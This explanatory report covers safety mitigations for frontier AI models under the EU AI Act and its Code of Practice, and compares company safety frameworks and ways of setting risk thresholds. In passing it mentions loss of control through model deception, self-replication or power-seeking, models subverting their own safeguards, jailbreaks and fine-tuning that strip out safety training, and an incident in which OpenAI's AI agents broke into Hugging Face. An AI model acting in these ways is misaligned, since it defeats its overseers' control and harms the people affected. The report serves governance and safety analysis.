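# Safety mitigations for frontier AI models: choosing, testing and justifying measures in design, deployment, governance and the wider ecosystem

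## What counts as a mitigation for systemic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These models, built by companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, can write software, explain biochemistry and carry out long series of tasks on a computer. Most of this ability is useful, but some of it could help a person do harm on a large scale, and a sufficiently capable model might do such harm without being asked. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a mitigation by any definition, but regulators, companies and researchers disagree on whether audits, board committees and agreements to share information with competitors also count.

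What counts as a mitigation matters because the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the provider of a highly capable model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to mitigate "systemic risk". A provider that counts its committees as mitigations will have a longer list to show a regulator than one that counts only changes to the model and its use, even if their models are equally dangerous.

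### Systemic risk in EU law

The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced with the duty itself in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model, sell the result and use it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Bankers use "systemic risk" more narrowly, for a failure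 that spreads from one institution to the whole financial system.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve.

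Independent experts wrote *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to help providers meet their duties. The European Commission published this voluntary code on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns systemic risk, and "the Code" here means that chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

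Signatories of the Code must consider four risks for every model that falls under it. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for an unskilled person to produce a weapon. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Deception, self-replication or power-seeking by the model could each cause this. The third is cyber offence, which covers large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Financial supervisors are already concerned about this risk, and the European Systemic Risk Board issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* in June 2026. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes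 decision-makers believe or do.

These four risks are a minimum. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and the Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. The choice of mitigations depends on the risk. Loss of control can occur without a malicious user, so checking customers' identities does not stop a model from evading its own developer.

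The Act also distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 97, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system that has a model as one component. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk AI systems", and the amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules.

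The distinction determines where a mitigation is located and who can remove it. A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters and is copied with them. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is usually part of the system around the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it without the filter. The Code binds only model providers, but its signatories recognise that they must also consider the surrounding software and computing resources, which affect how well mitigations work.

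### The legal duty and how far it reaches

Article 55(1) sets out four duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, along with the sources of those risks. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The second duty is the general duty to mitigate, and the article doesn't list measures that would satisfy it.

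According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, which fills some of the gap, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its examples mostly lie outside the model: accountability and governance processes, monitoring after release, measures over the model's whole lifecycle and cooperation with others along the value chain. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

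The recital is ambiguous, though, because its examples illustrate "assess and mitigate" taken together. A lawyer could argue that monitoring is a way of assessing risk rather than a mitigation. The Commission has settled part of this for its own purposes in its guidelines, which refer to "governance mitigations" that Article 55(1) requires. It expects providers to apply them throughout the lifecycle, which in its view starts with the large pre-training run, long before any release. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

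A provider whose model passes the computing threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission will consider evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it will not accept the argument that existing or planned mitigations have dealt with the risk. The law firm DLA Piper interprets the guidelines the same way in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The model keeps its classification, and the mitigations count towards the provider's duty under Article 55(1).

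This rule is right because attackers can get around mitigations, and a company can switch them off to save money or please customers. If putting mitigations in place lifted the obligation, nothing would oblige the company to keep them.

The rule is harder to apply to measures taken during training. The Commission lists data curation as information relevant to a model's capabilities, so a provider that kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data could present the gap as a fact about the model, while another provider would call it a mitigation. The provider would probably gain little from this, because a model that lacks knowledge of one field can still match the most advanced models in others.

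### The Code's three kinds of mitigation

The Code's glossary divides mitigations for systemic risk into three kinds, each tied to some of the signatories' ten commitments. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) act on the model and its use. Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model against theft, unauthorised release and unauthorised access. Governance mitigations (Commitments 1 and 7 to 10) are organisational: a safety framework (a standing document on how the company assesses and handles risk), a report to the AI Office on each model, clear responsibilities inside the company, reporting serious incidents, and keeping and publishing records.

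Commitments 2 to 4 fall outside this division because identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable all count as assessment. So under the Code, a test that reveals a model can help with a cyberattack is not a mitigation, and neither is monitoring after release, which belongs to risk analysis. Reporting the same findings to the AI Office is a mitigation. This is a little odd, and it shows that the glossary sorts duties more by their place in the Code than by their effect on harm.

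Signatories commit to safety mitigations that are "appropriate". That includes being robust enough against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, and against fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to strip the safeguards out. How the company releases the model also matters. Measure 5.1, the clause that contains this commitment, gives eight examples:

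1. filtering and cleaning the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
3. changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests;
4. staging access, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first or by holding the parameters back from public download;
5. offering tools that other actors can use to mitigate the model's risks;
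6. techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about how the model will behave;
7. techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents (models that act over many steps with little supervision), such as ways to identify a model, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents;
8. other emerging measures, such as making a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) transparent, or defending against a model that is able to subvert its other safeguards.

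A signatory need not use all eight and may use others. Offering tools to other actors and building safe ecosystems for agents differ somewhat from the rest because they work through people outside the company. The Code lists these ecosystem measures under safety and has no separate category for them.

In one case, the Code gives governance mitigations less weight than safety and security mitigations. If a signatory applies the acceptance criteria it set in advance and finds that a model's risks are too high, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, implement safety or security mitigations, and assess the risks again. Governance mitigations are not among these remedies, so a company that responded only by setting up a committee would not meet its commitment.

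### Other ways of drawing the line

Engineers in older industries have two terms for what AI companies call mitigation. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in technical standards, uses "risk reduction", while ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any organisation, uses "risk treatment". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the terms rest on different ideas of risk. Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO 31000 defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

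Treatment is a wider term than mitigation because an organisation can also treat a risk by transferring it to someone else or accepting it. An AI company that bought liability insurance would have treated a risk to itself, but the public would remain as exposed as before unless the insurer insisted on better safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" in the narrower sense for this reason. The AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, also supports the narrower sense.

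Guide 51 also ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. The assumption is that a safe design is likely to stay effective, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI mitigations in a similar order, by the level at which they act. Filtering the training data is closest to safe design. Fine-tuning a model to behave differently acts at the model level, monitoring or blocking its outputs acts at the system level, and measures at the ecosystem level come last.

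A company cannot infer how effective a measure will be from its level in the ranking alone, a difficulty that Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, emerging evidence suggests that data filtering can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does much less against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The scheme also omits governance and security measures, such as board committees and protections against stolen passwords, because Ziosi and colleagues wanted to keep their scope manageable.

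*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scope. It defines a mitigation in the usual way, as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The paper extracts 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks published by governments, standards bodies and researchers between 2023 and 2025, and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Only 12% of the mitigations are technical and security measures.

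| Category in Saeri and colleagues | Subcategories | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board structure and oversight; risk management; conflict-of-interest protections; whistleblower reporting and protection; safety decision frameworks; environmental impact management; societal impact assessment | 248 (30%) |
| Technical and security | Model and infrastructure security; model alignment; model safety engineering; content safety controls | 101 (12%) |
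| Operational process | Testing and auditing; data governance; access management; staged deployment; post-deployment monitoring; incident response and recovery | 295 (36%) |
| Transparency and accountability | System documentation; risk disclosure; incident reporting; governance disclosure; third-party system access; user rights and recourse | 171 (21%) |

These figures count entries in documents, not how many companies have adopted a measure or how well it works. Two long government documents, one American and one British, supply 45% of the entries. Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 entries, although the testing in it would mostly count as assessment under the Code. Model alignment, the work of making a model follow human values and intentions, has nine. Four of the 13 frameworks do not connect their mitigations to any particular risk, so a reader cannot tell what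 those measures are supposed to prevent.

Sixteen entries did not fit any category. Some were broad conditions, such as "safety culture", that Saeri and colleagues could not easily translate into a discrete action a company could take.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, drew the line much more tightly in its 2025 report on mitigations. It describes five types:

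- limiting what the model is capable of, for instance by filtering its training data;
- aligning its behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse;
- detecting harmful use and intervening;
- controlling access;
- supporting the wider ecosystem, for instance by sharing information with governments and defenders.

The report covers CBRN threats, cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, but not harmful manipulation, the fourth of the Code's risks. It also leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture.

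That omission limits the scope of the report and does not imply that governance is ineffective. The Forum calls the missing items "broader controls to reduce risk", so it accepts that they reduce risk. Elsewhere in the report, it divides mitigations into technical and "administrative" ones and gives governance frameworks and decision-making processes as examples of the administrative kind.

### Whether a committee can reduce harm

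Nearly everyone accepts that a mitigation lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The dispute is over how directly it has to do so.

On the narrow view, an audit does not itself reduce harm, because it neither changes the model nor blocks any user. If a developer removed its refusals, filters and access rules and kept only its audits, the audits would not stop an attacker. Ziosi and colleagues reason similarly about monitoring, which they say "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". Its value depends on whether a warning leads someone to review a case, restrict access or roll the system back. The argument applies more strongly to audits, which are further removed from the user. Policies and committees are also easy to add to a list of mitigations, and a long list can hide the absence of any measure that would stop an attack.

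The opposing view is that a measure can lower the probability of harm even if it acts indirectly. A vehicle inspector who finds worn brakes prevents the crash they would have caused, without stopping the car himself. Saeri and colleagues observe that a mitigation is only as effective as its implementation, and suggest that organisational conditions may explain why some organisations implement measures well and others do not. If so, a company that improves those conditions lowers the likelihood of harm in the ordinary sense.

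A small calculation shows what each side has right. Let *p* be the probability that a dangerous request leads to harm if nothing stops it. Let *q* be the probability that a trained refusal is properly in place at the time, and *r* the probability that the refusal, when in place, stops the request. The probability of harm is then

*p* × (1 − *q* × *r*).

Suppose *r* is 0.9, but careless updates to the model reduce *q* to 0.8. Then 28% of the original risk remains. If a committee requires a check before every update, and this raises *q* to 0.95, 14.5% remains, about half as much. Making the refusal perfect while leaving *q* at 0.8 would still leave 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show that better oversight can reduce risk more than a better safeguard.

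If *r* is zero because the attacker has a jailbreak that always works, raising *q* achieves nothing. The narrow view is therefore right that the committee's effect here depends entirely on another measure that works. A provider can also count the committee's effect twice. If it tests the refusal in the product as customers use it, the result already reflects both *q* and *r*, so crediting the committee separately would be an error.

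The formula omits a committee's ability to stop the release without relying on any other safeguard. A committee with that power acts on the harm directly, unlike one that can only advise, but both would count as governance under the Code and in the taxonomy of Saeri and colleagues.

### A test: name the step that changes

A better way to decide whether a measure counts is to write down how the harm would come about and name the step the measure changes. This adds little work for signatories of the Code, who already have to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and model the pathways that might lead to it. In a biological misuse scenario, for example, a company trains a model that has relevant knowledge and then releases it. A person with harmful intent gains access, and the model gives them useful help. The person makes a weapon and uses it, and health authorities respond.

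A refusal is clearly a mitigation because it changes the step at which the model would give useful help, but it works only against some attackers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. For an open-weight model, a refusal may therefore hold back a casual user but have almost no effect on a determined one. The provider should specify which attackers the mitigation is meant to stop, as well as which step it changes.

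A rule that admits only vetted users changes an earlier step, when a person gains access to the model. It makes access by someone with harmful intent less likely, but does not reduce the severity of the harm if such a person is admitted. Its benefit also shrinks if an equally capable model is freely available elsewhere. In a loss-of-control scenario, where the danger comes from the model itself, vetting outside customers may not change any step. Because the same measure can mitigate one risk and be irrelevant to another, lists that do not link measures to risks are of limited use.

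Whether a risk committee counts as a mitigation depends on its powers. If it can delay or prevent a release, and would do so on evidence the company might realistically face, it acts at the step where the model is released. If it can order a check on the model's refusals before each update, it makes them more likely to work when a dangerous request arrives, and the provider should say which safeguard the committee is making more reliable. If every decision would have been the same without the committee, it changes no step and isn't a mitigation. Many committees that exist on paper will fail this test. The same test applies to an audit, because its effect depends on what the company does with the findings.

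An incident-sharing scheme is the hardest of the four to classify. It can change the next attempt, but not the incident that a company reports through it. Another provider that learns of a new jailbreak can train its own model against it, so that the later request fails, and a health authority that hears early may respond faster and limit casualties. Both effects depend on the recipient. If the other provider files the report and does nothing, the scheme has not changed any step.

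A weakness of this test is that a measure gets credit only against harms that someone has thought to write down, and Ziosi and colleagues note that current methods struggle to capture the hazards of frontier AI comprehensively. A healthy safety culture may be most valuable when an engineer notices something strange that no written scenario covers and feels free to report it. Companies therefore have a good reason to want such a culture, and the governance duties in the Code apply whether or not a provider can trace their effect. But a provider that cannot name the step a measure affects has no basis for lowering its estimate of the risk.

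## Deciding how much risk must be removed

Before choosing mitigations, a provider needs to know how much risk they must remove. A filter that stops nine in ten dangerous requests may be enough for a model that adds little to what a textbook provides, but far too weak for one that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The Code treats this decision as a separate step, Commitment 4, but sets no figure for acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria (the rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to proceed) and justifies them in its safety framework.

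### From scenario to decision

Suppose a provider worried about cyberattacks is about to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Under Measure 2.2, the provider writes scenarios. In one, a criminal group with ordinary skills uses the model to find flaws in the control software of several water companies, breaks in and demands a ransom. The provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and detail are appropriate to the risk.

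The provider then models the steps that lead to the harm and estimates its probability and severity (Measures 3.3 and 3.4). The Code accepts a score such as "moderate", a matrix or a range of numbers. If the provider puts the yearly probability of the water attack at 1% to 3% and the damage at €1 billion to €5 billion, the expected loss is between €10 million and €150 million a year. The provider can add this range, though wide, to the ranges for other scenarios, which it could not do with scores such as "moderate". This matters because a signatory has to judge the model's overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately.

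Measure 4.1 then requires risk tiers, which are levels of danger that call for different safeguards. A signatory must define them in terms of what the model can do, though it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. This makes the signatory plan for its next model before it is under pressure to meet a launch date. For the cyber model, tier 1 might be finding familiar flaws in badly maintained software, tier 2 carrying out a whole attack on an ordinary company network, and tier 3 doing the same to well-defended infrastructure. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

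Signatories must use tiers for the four risks they are all required to consider. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The safety framework must also describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations that each tier requires. At tier 2, these might be a classifier that blocks attack code, access limited to vetted users, and protection of the model's parameters against organised criminals. Writing down the requirements early makes it harder for a company to finish a model and then set them to match the safeguards it already has.

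Next comes the safety margin, which has to allow for three uncertainties:

- the source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do;
- the mitigations may work less well than expected, because someone gets around them or switches them off, or because the model subverts them.

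Say the cyber model completes 40% of test attacks, and tier 2 begins at 50%. If earlier tests came out about 10 points too low, and better tools typically add 5 points after release, the provider should treat the model as having reached tier 2. It should also assume that its classifier will miss more attacks in use than in the laboratory.

The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, and companies have found it hard to quantify. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the capability threshold. The company removed the figure in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It now relies on informal estimates of how much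 further research will improve a model. These are more honest than a number nobody can check, but they are also easier to shrink when a launch is near.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, using it internally or selling it only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce the risks and reassess them before going ahead.

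### How good is good enough

The Code calls for tiers, margins and safety mitigations that are "appropriate", and for evaluations, risk models and risk estimates that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk at the time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

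Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model fails easy questions about laboratory work, the provider may not need an expensive trial with human volunteers. A provider may also use an unusual method if it can show that it is at least as safe.

"Best practice" and "state of the art" describe the quality of a method, not an amount of risk. A provider could use the best classifier in existence and still have a dangerous model. Best practice also depends on what providers do, so the standard falls if they all become careless. The state of the art is harder for them to lower because it includes research by other people.

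Proportionality and precaution, two of the Code's guiding principles, conflict when there is little evidence about a risk. Under proportionality, a provider should match the effort it puts into assessment, mitigation and paperwork to the size of the risk, which it can only do if it roughly knows that size. The precautionary principle applies to risks that scientific data are not yet sufficient to assess fully, and signatories accept that they should therefore consider how models are likely to develop when they identify risks.

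In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It applied its strictest security requirements without firm proof that the model had these capabilities. It had also just dealt with a break-in by its own AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and monitoring that used computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before tightening security, it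 would have worked on Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

Precaution also burdens other people. For example, restricting a model that finds software flaws hinders those who repair them. Testing cannot prove that a model is harmless, so it is sensible to start from a cautious assumption and relax it in proportion to the evidence.

### The levels that three companies have set

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did all three. Their thresholds for biological weapons look similar but measure the model's help against different baselines.

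| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025), under revision | 3.0 (2025) |
| Name for a tier | Capability or usage threshold | High or Critical threshold | Critical Capability Level |
| Lowest threshold for biological weapons | Model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
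| Starting point for comparison | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

If a company compared each model with whatever was available at the time, every release would raise the baseline for the next one. A series of small steps could then lead to a very dangerous model without any model crossing the threshold. In the thresholds shown here, all three companies avoid this by comparing the model with what was available in a fixed past year or with a world without the technology.

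Anthropic has changed its required level the most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this commitment with one list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

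For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends more for the industry as a whole. Under that recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause harm with such weapons, and would probably need security at about the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is roughly the risk that Anthropic thinks developers should remove but does not promise to remove on its own.

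Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. That version differs from version 3.3 mainly in clarifying the threshold for AI that automates AI research, discussed below.

**OpenAI** bases the required level of risk reduction on the harm it wants to prevent. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework also split the old model autonomy category, making self-improvement a fully tracked risk and moving the rest to a list for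 further research.

Much of this will soon change because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The company's draft guidelines would require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues.

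Google DeepMind identifies the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. Version 3.0 of its framework added harmful manipulation to the risks covered.

The Code requires tiers for all four of its specified risks. Google DeepMind's framework covers all four, with loss of control listed under misalignment, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet the requirement with their published thresholds alone. OpenAI has no threshold for harmful manipulation and lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a subject for research. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks or manipulation, though the company says it meets wider legal requirements through separate documents.

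### Tiers that are hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it is to make a tier measurable. Under one of two tests, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it sees or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. At the doubled rate, two years of progress would happen in one. For example, if "effective scale", a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, normally grew by a factor of 9 in a year, it would instead grow by a factor of 81.

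A company can't determine this from a test score, because it has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which it can't observe. Version 3.4 settled one of the disputes by specifying that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

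The difficulty became public in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's overall progress and the earlier statement concerns a single model, but someone who read only one of them could easily get the wrong impression.

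METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about which side of a threshold a model is on, the company should leave a safety margin by acting before its own best estimate reaches the threshold.

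### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A company may reach a tier that requires expensive safeguards while a rival is selling a similar model without them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written provisions that account for what other developers do.

OpenAI's provision is the most direct. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under the marginal risk section of its framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

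These conditions rule out simply copying the least careful company, but they allow a gradual decline. If one developer has no safeguards, a second could weaken its own and remain slightly better, and a third could then cite the second to justify doing the same. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic makes its strictest commitments depend on its competitors. Two commitments can apply once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards,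 and delay if necessary. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic does not firmly commit to waiting, but says it would strongly consider a pause.

If Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with other developers while the industry's absolute risk is high, the policy requires it to publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

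Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, contained a softer provision under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

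For signatories of the Code, such clauses have limited value in the EU. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable, with no general exception for companies whose competitors are careless. A signatory could therefore relax its framework and still fail to meet its commitment under the Code.

### Absolute and marginal risk

These clauses depend on a choice between two standards. The absolute standard requires the residual risk (what remains once mitigations are in place) to be below a fixed level. The relative or marginal standard is based on how much the model adds to existing risk.

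The marginal standard is based on sound reasoning. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one stops few attackers and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The Code applies this reasoning in one place. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

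The trouble starts when every developer applies the marginal standard separately. Imagine five developers, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution is one in a thousand. Together they add 0.5 percentage points, or one in two hundred. If that continued for ten years, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

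1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

Society has ended up with a 5% chance of catastrophe per decade, which it would never accept, even though no developer has miscalculated. If society would accept a total of 0.1 percentage points a year, each of the five developers could add only 0.02, a fifth of what each adds now. An absolute standard for a single company therefore has to take account of how many companies there are.

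The marginal standard does even worse if the models are substitutes. Suppose the 0.5 points come from attackers who could use any of the five models equally well. Removing one model would then change nothing, so each developer's marginal contribution would be zero and every developer would pass the test, even though the total would still be 0.5 points.

The same example supports the best objection to the absolute standard, which is that one developer's restraint achieves nothing if attackers switch to its rivals' models. Anthropic argues that restraint could even make matters worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development while the careful ones lost their ability to do safety research and influence policy.

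How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on how much of the risk moves elsewhere. Let *s* be the share of its dangerous use that shifts to rivals, and let *k* be how risky that use is there compared with before. In the example, restraint by one developer changes the yearly risk by

−0.1 + 0.1 × *s* × *k* percentage points.

If 80% of the use moves to equally risky models (*s* = 0.8, *k* = 1), total risk falls by only 0.02 points. If the same share moves to models that are twice as risky (*k* = 2), total risk rises by 0.06 points. So a careful company can be right that withdrawing its model would increase total risk.

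But this argument works best for misuse, where an attacker can choose between products. It works much less well for loss of control, because a rival's model does not replace the risk that this model escapes its developer's control. Competition could still lead the rival to build a more dangerous system, but a company would have to argue for that separately. The company also has to estimate *s* and *k* without seeing most of its rivals' safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in high values for both. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which competitive situation it is in.

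The reply also rests on the assumption that rivals will not change their behaviour. But fixed commitments were partly meant to change behaviour, starting inside the company that makes them. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who devised such policies in 2023, one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by ruling out a more capable model until the safeguards were ready. A company has less reason to hurry if it can justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals.

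Developers have also shown that they can pause unilaterally. OpenAI paused its training runs in August 2026. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is unclear from either case how much total risk fell. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for rules that would apply to all leading developers (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

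A company should report both its absolute and marginal risk figures. The absolute figure shows whether the public faces too much risk, and the marginal figure helps to show whether one company's restraint would reduce that risk. A low marginal figure is a reason to seek common rules, but it does not make the total risk acceptable. Anthropic's policy goes some way towards reporting both by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small. No company can by itself set the total risk that society will accept and divide it among competitors, and the Code does not do this either.

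## Measures built into the model during development

Once a provider has decided how much risk it must remove, it can start with the model itself. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge, for instance by rewarding good answers. Developers can filter the documents to change what the model knows, and use refusal training and a written specification of intended behaviour to change how it uses that knowledge.

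If customers can reach a model only through the provider's servers, the provider can combine measures built into the model with classifiers and vetted access. The safety of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the built-in measures, because anyone who downloads its parameters, also called weights, can run it without the provider's other controls.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

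Filtering training data appeals to developers because a model cannot easily reveal knowledge it never acquired. Removing knowledge later, which researchers call unlearning, has mostly failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that when outside teams attack unlearning methods, even the best fail after several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters.

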